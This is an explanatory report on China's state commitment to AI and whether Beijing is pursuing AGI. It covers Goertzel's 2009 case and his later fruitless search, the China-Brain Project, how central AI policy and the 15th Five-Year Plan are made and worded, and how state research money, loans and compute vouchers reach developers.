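# China's state commitment to technology and its effect on advanced AI and Singularity-relevant research

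## The argument that China could lead in advanced AI

China's leaders treat advanced technology as a matter of national strength, and the Chinese state can direct money and people to a chosen field faster than most governments. Since at least 2009, some AI researchers have argued that this could make China the first country to build a machine with human-level intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out an early and unusually detailed version of the argument, including its weak points. Eleven years later, he looked for the effort he had thought possible but did not find it.

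### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do. A program that only recognises faces or only plays chess is narrow AI. Who counts as having built AGI depends on the definition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), loosely defined it in an interview with Kuo for *The Diplomat* as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* defines it as matching or exceeding human skill at most cognitive operations. A system that did most office and laboratory work well but could not learn an unfamiliar trade would meet the definition in *Wuhan's AI Development* but not the one in the interview.

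The Chinese term for AGI can be ambiguous. Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence", for the same idea. Hannas and Chang, whose team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, find that the writers use the two terms interchangeably. But CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* translates the Chinese term as "General Purpose AI", which can simply mean one system with many uses. The phrase alone therefore does not show whether a Chinese official or company is pursuing human-level AI, and their stated goals and research are better evidence.

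Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines smarter than people drive technological change too fast for anyone to foresee. Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, ran the laboratory in China that Goertzel visited. He gave an extreme picture of superintelligence and the Singularity in *The Artilect War*, where he expected machines with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of humans.

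Post-human technology covers anything that could replace or deeply alter human capacities, such as AGI, brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement. It is associated with AGI partly for social reasons. Goertzel chaired Humanity+, an organisation that promotes using technology to enhance people. In an interview with Dambrot (2011), *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, he described AGI and transhumanism as "one big social and intellectual network". He conceded that this was largely his own way of working, and that some very solid AGI researchers had nothing to do with transhumanists.

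CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* offers a workable way to define the relevant Chinese research. It covers three fields that appear in the 2017 national AI plan (conventional computational AI, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces) and describes work at some 30 organisations. Genetic enhancement is also relevant because it would change human capacities directly. Better surveillance cameras are not relevant, regardless of how much the state spends on them, although the engineers and chips involved may later serve more general systems.

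### Goertzel's case, for and against

In *Will China Build AGI First?* (July 2009), Goertzel called a Chinese lead a definite possibility. He argued that AGI research could advance much faster in China than elsewhere if a moderate number of Western and Chinese researchers took up the opportunities on offer. He spent four weeks in China that summer, where he organised a first AGI summer school and worked with de Garis's Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen University. He also wanted to check his friend's stories about the country's potential.

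Several of Goertzel's reasons concern the state. Because government is centralised, a decision at the top to value a technology could quickly bring it massive resources, though he added that things in China often move very slowly. The government wanted advanced technology both for its practical uses and to display national strength. Chinese research funders also had no bias against AI. The field elsewhere had gone through "AI winters", when funding dried up after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, but China had never had one. Funders there therefore regarded AGI like any other advanced technology, though Goertzel did not say that they were keen on it in particular.

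He also argued that Chinese universities taught advanced mathematics and algorithm theory very well, that students and researchers would work long hours, that the economy was growing through a world recession, and that foreign funding would go a long way because highly educated labour was cheap. Cheap labour looks like a temporary advantage, since wages tend to rise in a fast-growing country.

He also saw four obstacles. University education was limited to narrow disciplines, while AGI needs knowledge from many. China lacked a large, cutting-edge software industry and the habit of "agile" management that comes with one. Agile teams build a complex program in short cycles and revise the plan as they go. In many workplaces, people did not feel free to offer new ideas or criticise those of their seniors. Restrictions on travel and the internet cut researchers off from colleagues abroad, and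 the government was then blocking the site that hosted Goertzel's blog.

One reader, who had lived in China for most of 25 years and had run operations at an IT outsourcing company there, thought this was far too generous. The reader said that good programmers were exceedingly hard to find and that their big weakness was creativity. Goertzel replied that the AI students he had met at Wuhan and Xiamen had also seemed short of ideas at first, but turned out to be shy about sharing them. He attributed part of the problem to universities teaching software engineering separately from computer science, but neither he nor the reader gave any figures.

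Goertzel concluded that China could leapfrog other nations "IF" (his capitals) it attracted enough foreign AGI experts. He wanted foreigners for their knowledge of interdisciplinary teaching, agile projects and running a research group without much hierarchy, and because they could get away with more disruption in a Chinese university than a Chinese colleague could. He did not think Chinese researchers lacked ideas about AGI. The foreigners' presence would also draw in visitors and send students abroad, which would ease the isolation.

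Goertzel saw why foreign research leaders might not come to China. Pay was low by international standards, spouses would struggle to find work, the political system put some people off, and a job at a little-known university could harm a career. He also counted low pay as an advantage for China, because it made labour cheap. He ended by predicting that if China failed to take the lead, it would be because it had not recruited and kept a critical mass of foreign research leaders. Goertzel had a stake in this. He said in the post that he was considering moving to China, or spending a semester there each year, and that he was discussing AGI funding with Chinese universities, though he found the discussions mildly confusing.

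De Garis had named the same condition two years earlier. He told Nason (2007), in *Hugo de Garis*, that whether China would be first to human-level AI depended on attracting the most talented researchers and, above all, on keeping them. Japan, where he had worked for eight years, had attracted many Western researchers in the 1990s and then lost nearly all of them. Goertzel considered centralised government an asset with some drawbacks, but de Garis did not expect many researchers to move to China until it had high salaries, free speech and democratic institutions, which he thought might take 10 to 15 years. In 2022, after 15 years, the Communist Party was still in sole control.

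Goertzel's optimism assumes that AGI is held back mainly by a lack of effort, a premise that a sceptic could reject outright. According to *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, he once gave a talk arguing that humanity could reach the Singularity within a decade if it really tried. If he is right, a government able to mobilise resources can supply what is missing, but mobilisation would help much less if AGI depends on a scientific idea that nobody has had.

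### The China-Brain Project

De Garis's laboratory tested the argument on a small scale. *The China-Brain Project*, an October 2008 progress report by De Garis, Zhou and colleagues, described a four-year effort with about 20 people and 10.5 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million at the time. Fujian province supported it as a "key lab". The aim was to build China's first artificial brain, which would control a waist-high, two-legged robot called Nao.

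The brain was to consist of 10,000 to 50,000 small neural networks, programs that turn an input such as an image into an output signal. Software produced each of these modules by taking a population of networks, randomly altering their connections and connection strengths, and searching for versions that did one set task well, such as recognising a particular face. The team hoped that special circuit boards would cut the search time to about a second per module. People called "brain architects" would then decide which modules fed into which others, and a computer would process the whole assembly's signals fast enough to run the robot.

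By October 2008 the team had run its first tests of single modules. They photographed six people from five angles each and evolved a module to respond to one person, using three pictures of that person and three each of two others. The module also responded strongly to pictures of that person that had not been used to evolve it. A module for detecting shoes rejected faces about 95% of the time. These are narrow pattern-recognition results on a tiny set of images, and the robot's movements were to come from its French manufacturer's software. The team said it hoped that in 2011 a casual observer would feel the robot "has a brain behind it" and be impressed enough for the funding to continue.

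De Garis's policy ambitions far exceeded his budget. He wrote that China had been catching up with the West for decades and should now aim to lead. He and his allies planned to ask the ministers of education and of science and technology for a 20-year strategy. It would start with artificial-brain laboratories in universities across the country, give the best of them provincial and then national status, and within five to ten years create a state agency modelled on NASA, with thousands of staff building brains for home robots. He expected this industry to be the world's biggest by about 2030. Some outsiders took the prospect seriously. *The China Brain Project and the future of industry*, a blog post from March 2009, repeated a conference-goer's remark that AI programmes might leave the struggling American economy to work with him.

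The project got as far as planning to combine its evolved networks, for perception and action, with OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI software, for thinking. In October 2010, *OpenCog Recap #6* (Wigmore, 2010) pointed to a video of OpenCog steering a Nao robot but did not say where the work took place. De Garis retired that year, before the four years were up. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) introduced him as the laboratory's past director and said he was making home videos of lectures on graduate mathematics and physics. A chapter by de Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011) still described in the future tense what the brain would contain. Goertzel kept a research post at Xiamen, but the AGI project he described to Dambrot in June 2011 was at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The Hong Kong government and his own company were paying for a two-year effort there to put OpenCog into a video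 game.

The project had only $1.5 million and provincial backing, so it does not test what the Chinese state can do when it mobilises. It does bear on two of Goertzel's smaller claims. A foreigner could get public money in China for something called an artificial brain, and the dean of his school liked to call it the "Conscious Robot Project", which fits Goertzel's claim that such work carried no stigma there. But the university kept its foreign research leader for only a few years, and both men had said that everything would depend on retention.

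### The search that came up empty

In an email debate on 1 January 2021, one AGI enthusiast was convinced that China was pursuing AGI with the utmost urgency. Goertzel replied that he had looked "moderately hard" for evidence of this at the top Chinese technology companies and universities and had found none. He had lived in Hong Kong for nine years and had met the AGI-minded teams at Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, as well as leading professors at Tsinghua, Fudan and Peking universities. China then had no counterpart to DeepMind or OpenAI, the two Western laboratories best known for pursuing AGI, and he saw no sign in Chinese hiring of a big secret project.

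Goertzel's explanation reversed his 2009 argument. He thought the government valued stability and feared AGI because nobody could expect to control such a system in any simple way. It wanted a collection of narrow AIs for specific purposes instead. A centralised state can also choose not to speed up a technology, and Goertzel suspected that insisting on control would slow any AGI project. He said much the same of the American military and, to a lesser degree, of large Western technology firms. He still acknowledged that China had tremendous resources to use if its government changed its mind.

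This is one person's informal survey, and it describes the end of 2020. By contrast, CSET's summary of *China's Cognitive AI Research* reports that a broad segment of credible Chinese scholars takes the quest for AGI seriously, under a mandate to win a "first mover advantage". The two accounts could both be true, since many professors can work towards AGI in earnest while no company or ministry treats it as urgent. The situation may also have changed soon afterwards. CSET's Wuhan study reports that in November 2022 a group of AGI researchers from Beijing opened an institute in Wuhan to build a large-scale simulator of society.

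### The links in the argument

Goertzel's case requires commitment from China's leaders to produce resources, the resources to produce research, and the research to produce capability. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. In his account, favourable attitudes make each step easier.

In 2009 Goertzel wrote only that resources could flow to a technology if China's central administration decided to value it. Leaders can value AI for factories and weapons without caring about AGI, and his 2021 search suggests that this was roughly the case. Evidence of a commitment to AGI would be a stated goal of building general intelligence, backed by budgets and deadlines.

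Resources then have to reach people who can use them. De Garis's plan passed from ministries to university laboratories to a national agency to industry, and money can be misdirected at each step. Researchers may also choose the wrong method. A state can fund a mistaken approach as readily as a sound one, and a centralised state can do so on a larger scale. De Garis's team planned to evolve thousands of tiny modules for people to wire together, but the systems that later dominated AI were very large networks whose connections adjust together during training.

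China's capability in advanced AI has to be judged by what its finished systems can do, not by counts of papers and institutes. Even a strong Chinese system would not prove that state commitment produced it, since a private company might have built it with its own money or with methods that foreigners had published. Goertzel more or less invited the use of his methods by insisting that his work with the Xiamen laboratory be open source, so that no government would own the result.

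The claim about attitudes had the weakest support in 2009. Goertzel had an impression of funders and had met some internationally minded students, but neither is much evidence of how the Chinese public would react to brain implants or genetic enhancement.

### Three meanings of catching up

People who say China is catching up in AI may mean that its best systems score as well as the best American ones, that they trail by less time than they used to, or that they will soon overtake them. In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

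Two systems with equal scores have no performance gap, which is the difference between their scores on the same test on the same date. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach a score that the leader has already reached. If both systems improve at the same steady rate, the gap equals that rate multiplied by the lag. For example, if both gain 2 points a month and the follower is 6 months behind, the gap is 12 points. If both then gain 4 points a month and the lag falls to 4 months, the gap grows to 16 points even though the lag is shorter. The gap can also vanish while the lag persists on harder problems, because the test has become too easy and both systems score near the maximum.

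Overtaking means reaching a new level of ability first. A shrinking lag is weak evidence that a follower will do this, because the follower can read the leader's papers and knows that the goal is achievable, and it loses both advantages once it catches up. Goertzel's post mentions both "much faster" progress, which would shrink a lag, and the ability to "leapfrog", which means overtaking. The strengths he lists seem better suited to catching up. Central direction, long hours and good mathematical training help a great deal when someone else has already shown what to build. He wanted foreign experts to correct deference to seniors, narrow disciplines and isolation, which do the most damage when no one has shown what to build.

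## How central strategy is made and what it says about AGI

China's leaders have written AGI into national policy, but only as a research direction, with no deadline, budget or single large project. Their numerical targets are for how widely people and businesses use AI. Some analysts read these policies as proof that Beijing is pursuing AGI as a state goal, while others think it mostly wants useful software in factories and clinics. Both groups cite real documents, so it helps to know who writes them and who has to act on them.

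### From Party decision to local target

The central decision that Goertzel's argument relies on has to pass through several layers of government, and people at each layer can change what it means.

The Communist Party's Politburo, roughly two dozen top leaders, first settles the priority and the wording, sometimes at a "collective study session" on one subject, such as those on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. For a Five-Year Plan, the Party's Central Committee, a larger body of senior members, then adopts recommendations on what the plan should contain. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, explained the latest set to the committee in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee* (2025). The State Council, China's cabinet, then drafts the full plan, and the legislature, the National People's Congress, approves it. The Congress's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026)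 is the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030.

The State Council can also issue a policy for a single field. It did so for AI in 2017 and again in August 2025, with *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The 2025 text is officially a set of "opinions", but it is an instruction to every provincial government and ministry.

Ministries then write measures for their own fields. The industry ministry published a three-year AI plan in December 2017, five months after the State Council's, and the text is in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*. The 2025 opinions led to more of these measures than the 2017 plan did. The National Development and Reform Commission, which is the main economic planning agency, and the energy regulator issued *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+”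 Energy* (2025). CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* covers schools. Under the measures for factories, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, officials are to pick 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for others to copy.

The same national goal can bring companies subsidies in one year and inspections in another, depending on which ministry leads AI policy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders push for growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. The science ministry coordinated AI policy from 2017. The internet regulator took over in the crackdown on technology companies after 2020, and the planning agency gained influence after ChatGPT showed that China was behind.

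Provinces and cities then issue their own plans. On 31 July 2026 Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, sent its districts and counties *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, 2026), a local AI plan for the same five years. The plan copies the State Council's national target of more than 90% adoption by 2030 and adds a local target of a core AI industry worth over 250 billion yuan.

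The 15th Five-Year Plan has 20 headline indicators, of which eight are binding. These include grain capacity, forest cover and carbon emissions per unit of output, and planners assign responsibility for them to particular ministries and regions. The other 12 are "anticipated", which means that governments should create good conditions for meeting them but don't have to guarantee the result. All the innovation indicators are anticipated: growth in research spending of more than 7% a year, more high-value patents, and a rise in the digital economy from 10.5% to 12.5% of output. None of the 20 indicators measures AI capability, so provincial governors are not accountable for reaching AGI by a set date.

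How officials are assessed affects how they carry out the plan. Regions must report their progress to the Party leadership, superiors assess local officials on results, and careers depend on those assessments. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gives an example of how this goes wrong. Local governments raced to build data centres to hit digital targets, often without considering the power supply or whether anyone wanted the computing. The new plan's drafters evidently know about the problem, since they call for "orderly" construction, warn against building too far ahead of need, and tell officials to hold a "correct view" of what counts as an achievement.

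These incentives probably favour adoption over AGI at every level below the top. A mayor can show visitors a benchmark factory within one term, while a laboratory working on general intelligence may go a decade without results to show, and will look wasteful if it fails.

Ideas also reach the central government from below. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI that included "exploring new paths toward AGI" (translated by Johnson, 2025, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). The national plan used almost the same phrase three years later. Companies can act even earlier. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and describe the bureaucracy as "lurching into motion" behind them.

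### The 2017 plan

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 was China's first national strategy for the whole field. China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) summarises the plan's goals, which were to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030. The plan is best known for saying that China should become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

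According to DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, the plan also called for using the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on major AI projects, a principle that sounds much like Goertzel's argument. Another principle put the market in charge of turning research into products and limited the government to planning, support and regulation.

通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, occurs once, in a phrase that Johnson translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The phrase describes a kind of mathematical model for researchers to study, which is a much narrower goal than building a machine with human-level intelligence. Johnson takes it as proof that general intelligence was a core research target from the start. Later in the same article, he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the term, which contradicts his own quotation.

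Singer and Sheehan doubt that the leadership was thinking in such terms. They argue that Chinese leaders then understood AI through particular uses, such as recognising faces and speech or automating factories, and did not see the potential of generative models. Xi used more ambitious language in a speech to the Politburo in October 2018, urging scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of AI and calling the technology a strategic lever in global competition. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI, but thinks he was assuming it. Xi could equally have been assuming better chips and algorithms, so the speech is weak evidence either way.

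By the early 2020s many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up in AI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that belief. In five years the 2017 plan had mobilised people and heavy investment as intended, but mostly for the kinds of AI that officials could already imagine.

### What the Politburo meant by 通用人工智能

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, an early 2025 essay written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, treats this as the first time China's top leaders used the term.

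The term can mean either human-level AI or AI with many uses, so translators have to choose. The 15th Five-Year Plan uses the same characters, which EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates as "general AI", the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) as "AGI", and Johanna Costigan's contribution to the DigiChina forum as "general-purpose AI". English readers could form different impressions of China's ambitions depending on which translation they read.

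After a big policy announcement, Party media usually publish articles that explain the wording. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, referred to the 2023 Politburo meeting a couple of months later and explained the term by contrasting it with "specialized AI". The article described general AI as able to do multiple tasks and still in its "early stages". ChinaTalk's believer replies that everyone was talking about human-level AI that spring, so the leaders must have had it in mind. That may be true of some of them, but lower officials had to rely on the newspaper article.

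The weaker meaning fits the 2026 plan less well. The plan refers to "exploring" paths to 通用人工智能, and its next sentence tells developers to advance general-purpose large models, alongside models for particular industries. It uses a different term, 通用大模型, for the general-purpose models. Companies already sell these, so a path to them would not need exploring. The plan therefore seems to use 通用人工智能 to mean something beyond today's general-purpose models, although it does not say how far beyond.

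### The AI+ targets

The August 2025 opinions launched the AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan* reports that the plan aims for adoption of new AI applications, such as intelligent devices and software agents, to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan also calls for China to complete the move to an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

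These are the firmest numerical targets in Chinese AI strategy, and they all concern the use of AI. China could reach 90% with models no better than those of 2025, or with models copied from abroad, and it could miss the target even with the world's best model if small firms did not want it.

The State Council's opinions also ask for research on several approaches to AI and for more data, computing power and skilled people. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI plus policy* notes that they give a role to state capital and encourage patient private investors. Johnson argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation, but none of the passages he quotes from the opinions contains the term. He counts large models and agents as a form of AGI, which makes his conclusion true more or less by definition.

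### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI far more often than the previous one. Writing for DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counted 52 mentions, compared with six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter article, refers to "all 30 mentions". The Chinese term for AI, 人工智能, occurs 53 times in the official text, including headings and the name "AI+", so Chorzempa was counting words. Those 53 uses fall into 27 paragraphs and boxed items, which is close to the newsletter's 30, so that figure is probably a count of passages. One box on the AI+ Initiative contains 17 of the uses.

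One of the 53 refers to AGI. The sentence encourages innovation in systems that handle several kinds of data, software agents, embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other machine) and "swarm intelligence", and calls for exploring development paths towards AGI (通用人工智能). The newsletter calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo's mention in 2023. It appears to be the term's first use in a Five-Year Plan, though the State Council had already used it in 2017.

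A second, less noticed passage appears in a box on frontier science. Under brain research, the planners call for building "brain-inspired general intelligence systems". "Building" is stronger than "explore", which supports the view that China takes unconventional routes to AGI seriously. But the phrase comes at the end of an entry mainly about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases.

Elsewhere, the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of technologies that includes chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not among those named. It appears in the next section, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, as a frontier field that needs a strategy. Better chips and software would help Chinese AI developers, who lack them, so the omission matters less than it might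 seem. But a government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably have said that it wanted the chips for that purpose.

Elsewhere in the same box on frontier science, the planners name specific machines they want developed: a reusable heavy rocket, a deep-sea station, and a fault-tolerant quantum computer. The AI entry lists high-performance chips, a reliable software stack, new model architectures, research on interpretable algorithms, and work on safety, but it names no system to build. In the chapter on computing power, the planners want to study the case for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters before deciding whether to build one.

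They also leave the choice of method fairly open. Companies that lead state research projects are to have more say over technical methods and spending. This reduces the risk that the country commits to one mistaken approach, but it also makes the effort harder to concentrate.

Readers disagree about the tone. Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, calls AI the plan's "organizing logic" for industrial change. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, finds the government's language "remarkably subdued" compared with the success of Chinese models. Both descriptions seem fair, because the planners expect AI to change nearly every industry but say little about how intelligent it might become.

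Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, does not mention AGI. At the legislative session where the report was presented, the head of the planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce over 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The industry minister said that AI must "remain under the control of people".

Xi took the same line at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control". He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", so he was treating AI as more than an industrial input. But he did not mention AGI in his four proposals for the world or in his account of China's own policy. He spoke of the AI+ Initiative, smart devices, open-source software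 and help for poorer countries. His stress on control fits Goertzel's suspicion in 2021 that Chinese leaders feared a system they could not direct, though one would expect any head of state to say the same at a conference on AI governance.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, makes the fullest case that AGI is a state aim. He argues that Beijing treats frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI across the economy as inseparable goals. Wide use brings money and political legitimacy, which support work on the breakthroughs, and the breakthroughs give China a general intelligence that foreigners cannot cut off. On this view, it is a mistake to cite the AI+ Initiative as evidence that Beijing is not interested in AGI. Hannas and Chang at CSET also regard AGI as a Chinese state aim, mainly because of what Chinese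 scientists write and work on.

On the other side, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's "long-term developmental goals" with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. ChinaTalk sides with the sceptic in its debate and finds no clear evidence that senior Chinese policymakers expect AGI soon.

Johnson and ChinaTalk are partly answering different questions. Johnson tries to show that Chinese leaders want AGI, while ChinaTalk examines whether they believe it will arrive within years and are spending accordingly. A government can want a technology without being in a rush to get it, as many governments do with fusion power.

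Johnson is right that the term has spread. It went from a single phrase in 2017 to a Politburo statement, then to policies in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai, and finally to the Five-Year Plan. Its repeated use is evidence against the claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI. However, the local policies seem less ambitious in their details. Anhui's 2023 contest for "general AI" drew more than 300 teams and offered some winners large subsidies if they settled in the province, but it was a contest for applications. ChinaTalk's sceptic finds the same emphasis in other local policies, which focus on healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

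Johnson also quotes the head of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, who called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson infers that the party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary, but this inference is weak. The founder of the AI company DeepSeek has said that its destination is AGI, and other Chinese founders talk in much the same way. They speak for their firms, though, and have investors and recruits to impress, and the state could welcome their results without sharing their goal.

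The budget figures available in early 2025 support the sceptics' view. ChinaTalk puts spending on the central government's AI "megaproject" at about $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry later included AGI in a funding round, it asked for data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry listed AGI beside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. State banks and national funds provide much larger sums, but these cover robots, new materials and drones as well as AI.

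One reasonable objection to the budget test is that American companies, not the American government, pay for most of the American pursuit of AGI, so Washington would have failed the test too. If Chinese companies are racing and the state helps them with chips, power and data, Beijing may not need an AGI budget of its own. China as a country could therefore be racing, but this doesn't support the claim that central planners are directing the race, which Goertzel's argument about centralised government requires.

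The lack of a single large AGI project is the sceptics' best evidence. Chinese leaders know how to run one. They often invoke "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced nuclear weapons and a satellite, and they use the term "new national system" for mobilising laboratories, companies and ministries together. Johnson thinks this system is already at work on AGI. ChinaTalk found no sign of that, only abstract talk of mobilisation, and the 2026 plan did not add an AGI project to its list. In early 2025 Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of the Party's science commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI.

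Ding might have been trying to reassure Washington, as ChinaTalk's believer suggests, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. But a Five-Year Plan works by showing thousands of officials what their superiors will reward, so a secret aim could not motivate them. A small secret laboratory would be easier to hide than a national mobilisation, which would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers.

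Beijing seems to want AGI as one long-term research goal among many, while it organises its ministries and local governments around the use of AI. That is a real change since Goertzel's fruitless search in 2020, but it is still not a race. ChinaTalk names two developments that would change this assessment: a radical concentration of resources and a shift in how leaders talk in public. The first would most likely come through the proposal for ultra-large computing clusters. If the State Council moves from studying them to building one and reserves it for a few developers of frontier models, the sceptics' best argument will no longer hold.

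## How state money reaches AI developers

Chinese planners have set no budget for AGI, and the government publishes no total for what it spends on AI. Its money reaches developers through research grants, tax breaks, loans, local subsidies and, above all, investment funds that buy shares in companies. State investors now supply most of the capital in Chinese private equity. But DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer of AI models, became famous without outside shareholders and had none until 2026.

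### What China spends on research, and how much of it is AI

China spent 3.93 trillion yuan (about $570 billion) on research and development in 2025, or 2.80% of its economic output, according to the statistics bureau's final count, released in October (国家统计局, *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报*, 2026). Only the United States spends more. *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势* (刘, 2026) reports that China ranked 12th in spending relative to the size of its economy and passed the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the first time. Spending grew by an average of 10% a year between 2021 and 2025, so growth could slow and still meet the 7% target in the new Five-Year Plan.

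Basic research, meaning work with no particular use in view, received 283 billion yuan, or 7.21% of the total. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 7.08%. More than 80% of the total went to developing products and processes. Under the bureau's definitions, a company that trains a large model to sell is doing development, so the basic research figure is a poor measure of spending on frontier models. The figure matters more if AGI still requires a new scientific idea.

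Companies carried out 77.4% of the research, close to the American proportion. The state may have paid for more than the remaining 23%, because the bureau classifies research by who does it, so a ministry's grant to a company counts as company research. The state also owns many of the companies. Xinhua's *China's SOEs administered by central government expand R&D investment* (2026) reports that firms owned directly by the central government spent 1.1 trillion yuan on research in 2025. That equals more than a third of all company research, although the regulator of state assets and the statistics bureau may count research differently.

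Government science budgets came to 1.32 trillion yuan, and local governments spent two-thirds of that. The budgets grew by 4.4%, about half as fast as research spending overall. The 1.32 trillion yuan can't be used to calculate the state's share of research spending, because it includes science spending that is not research and leaves out research that state-owned companies fund themselves.

Nobody has a good figure for AI's share of this money. In 2019, CSET made an early estimate that Chinese governments had spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, including military research. Its researchers had only low to moderate confidence in that range, but they were more confident that other estimates then circulating, of tens of billions a year, were too high. The CSET estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers a period before large language models.

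More recent figures are much bigger but measure different things. In June 2025, analysts at Bank of America forecast that the government would account for up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of that year's capital spending on AI, which is mostly data centres and equipment. The industry ministry puts the size of China's "core" AI industry in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, as reported in 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure investment. Public spending on AI has probably grown several times over since 2018, but the increase can't be calculated precisely.

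### Grants, tax breaks, loans and vouchers

Research grants are the oldest channel. A scientist applies to a national programme, other scientists review the proposal, and the money goes to the scientist's university or institute. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of grants for basic science, funded 58,800 projects in 2025.

Shanghai's figures give an idea of the size of these grants. In *数看上海科技*, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reports that the city's researchers won 5,484 foundation projects worth 3.91 billion yuan, an average of about 710,000 yuan (roughly $100,000) each. They also led 81 of the state's "major projects", with 2.16 billion yuan from the central budget, or about 27 million yuan each. In the state's key research programme, they led 120 projects with 831 million yuan, or about 7 million yuan each. All three programmes cover other fields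 as well as AI, including medicine and materials.

Grants of this size suit a professor with a few students. They can pay for new algorithms, theory and training that later help companies, but even the largest would be a tiny share of spending at a company training frontier models. Shanghai's city government had a science budget of 67 billion yuan, about ten times what the city got from the three national programmes together. Provinces and cities therefore have a lot of say over what public money buys, regardless of what the State Council has written.

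Tax breaks let companies choose what to research. A Chinese company can deduct twice its research spending from its taxable income, so research lowers its tax bill more than the same amount of ordinary spending would. A profitable company such as Tencent can use the deduction at once, but a young AI developer that loses money every year has no tax bill to reduce, so it benefits only if it later becomes profitable.

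State banks can lend on a far larger scale. In January 2025 Bank of China, one of the biggest, promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies across the AI supply chain, including 300 billion yuan in shares and bonds. Loans suit research poorly because the lender loses its money if the project fails and earns only interest if it succeeds. Banks prefer borrowers with predictable income or assets they can seize, such as data centre operators and robot factories, over laboratories exploring new routes to general intelligence, which have neither.

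Local subsidies include cash, cheap offices and housing for recruits. A newer kind is the voucher for compute, the computing power used to train and run models. A company applies to the city for a voucher and rents processors from an approved data centre, and the city pays part of the bill. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. Vouchers are harder to abuse than cash because a company can't easily spend them on anything else. They also bring customers to data centres that local governments were too eager to build. A voucher can keep a small company going for a few months, but 600 million yuan divided among hundreds of applicants will not produce a frontier model.

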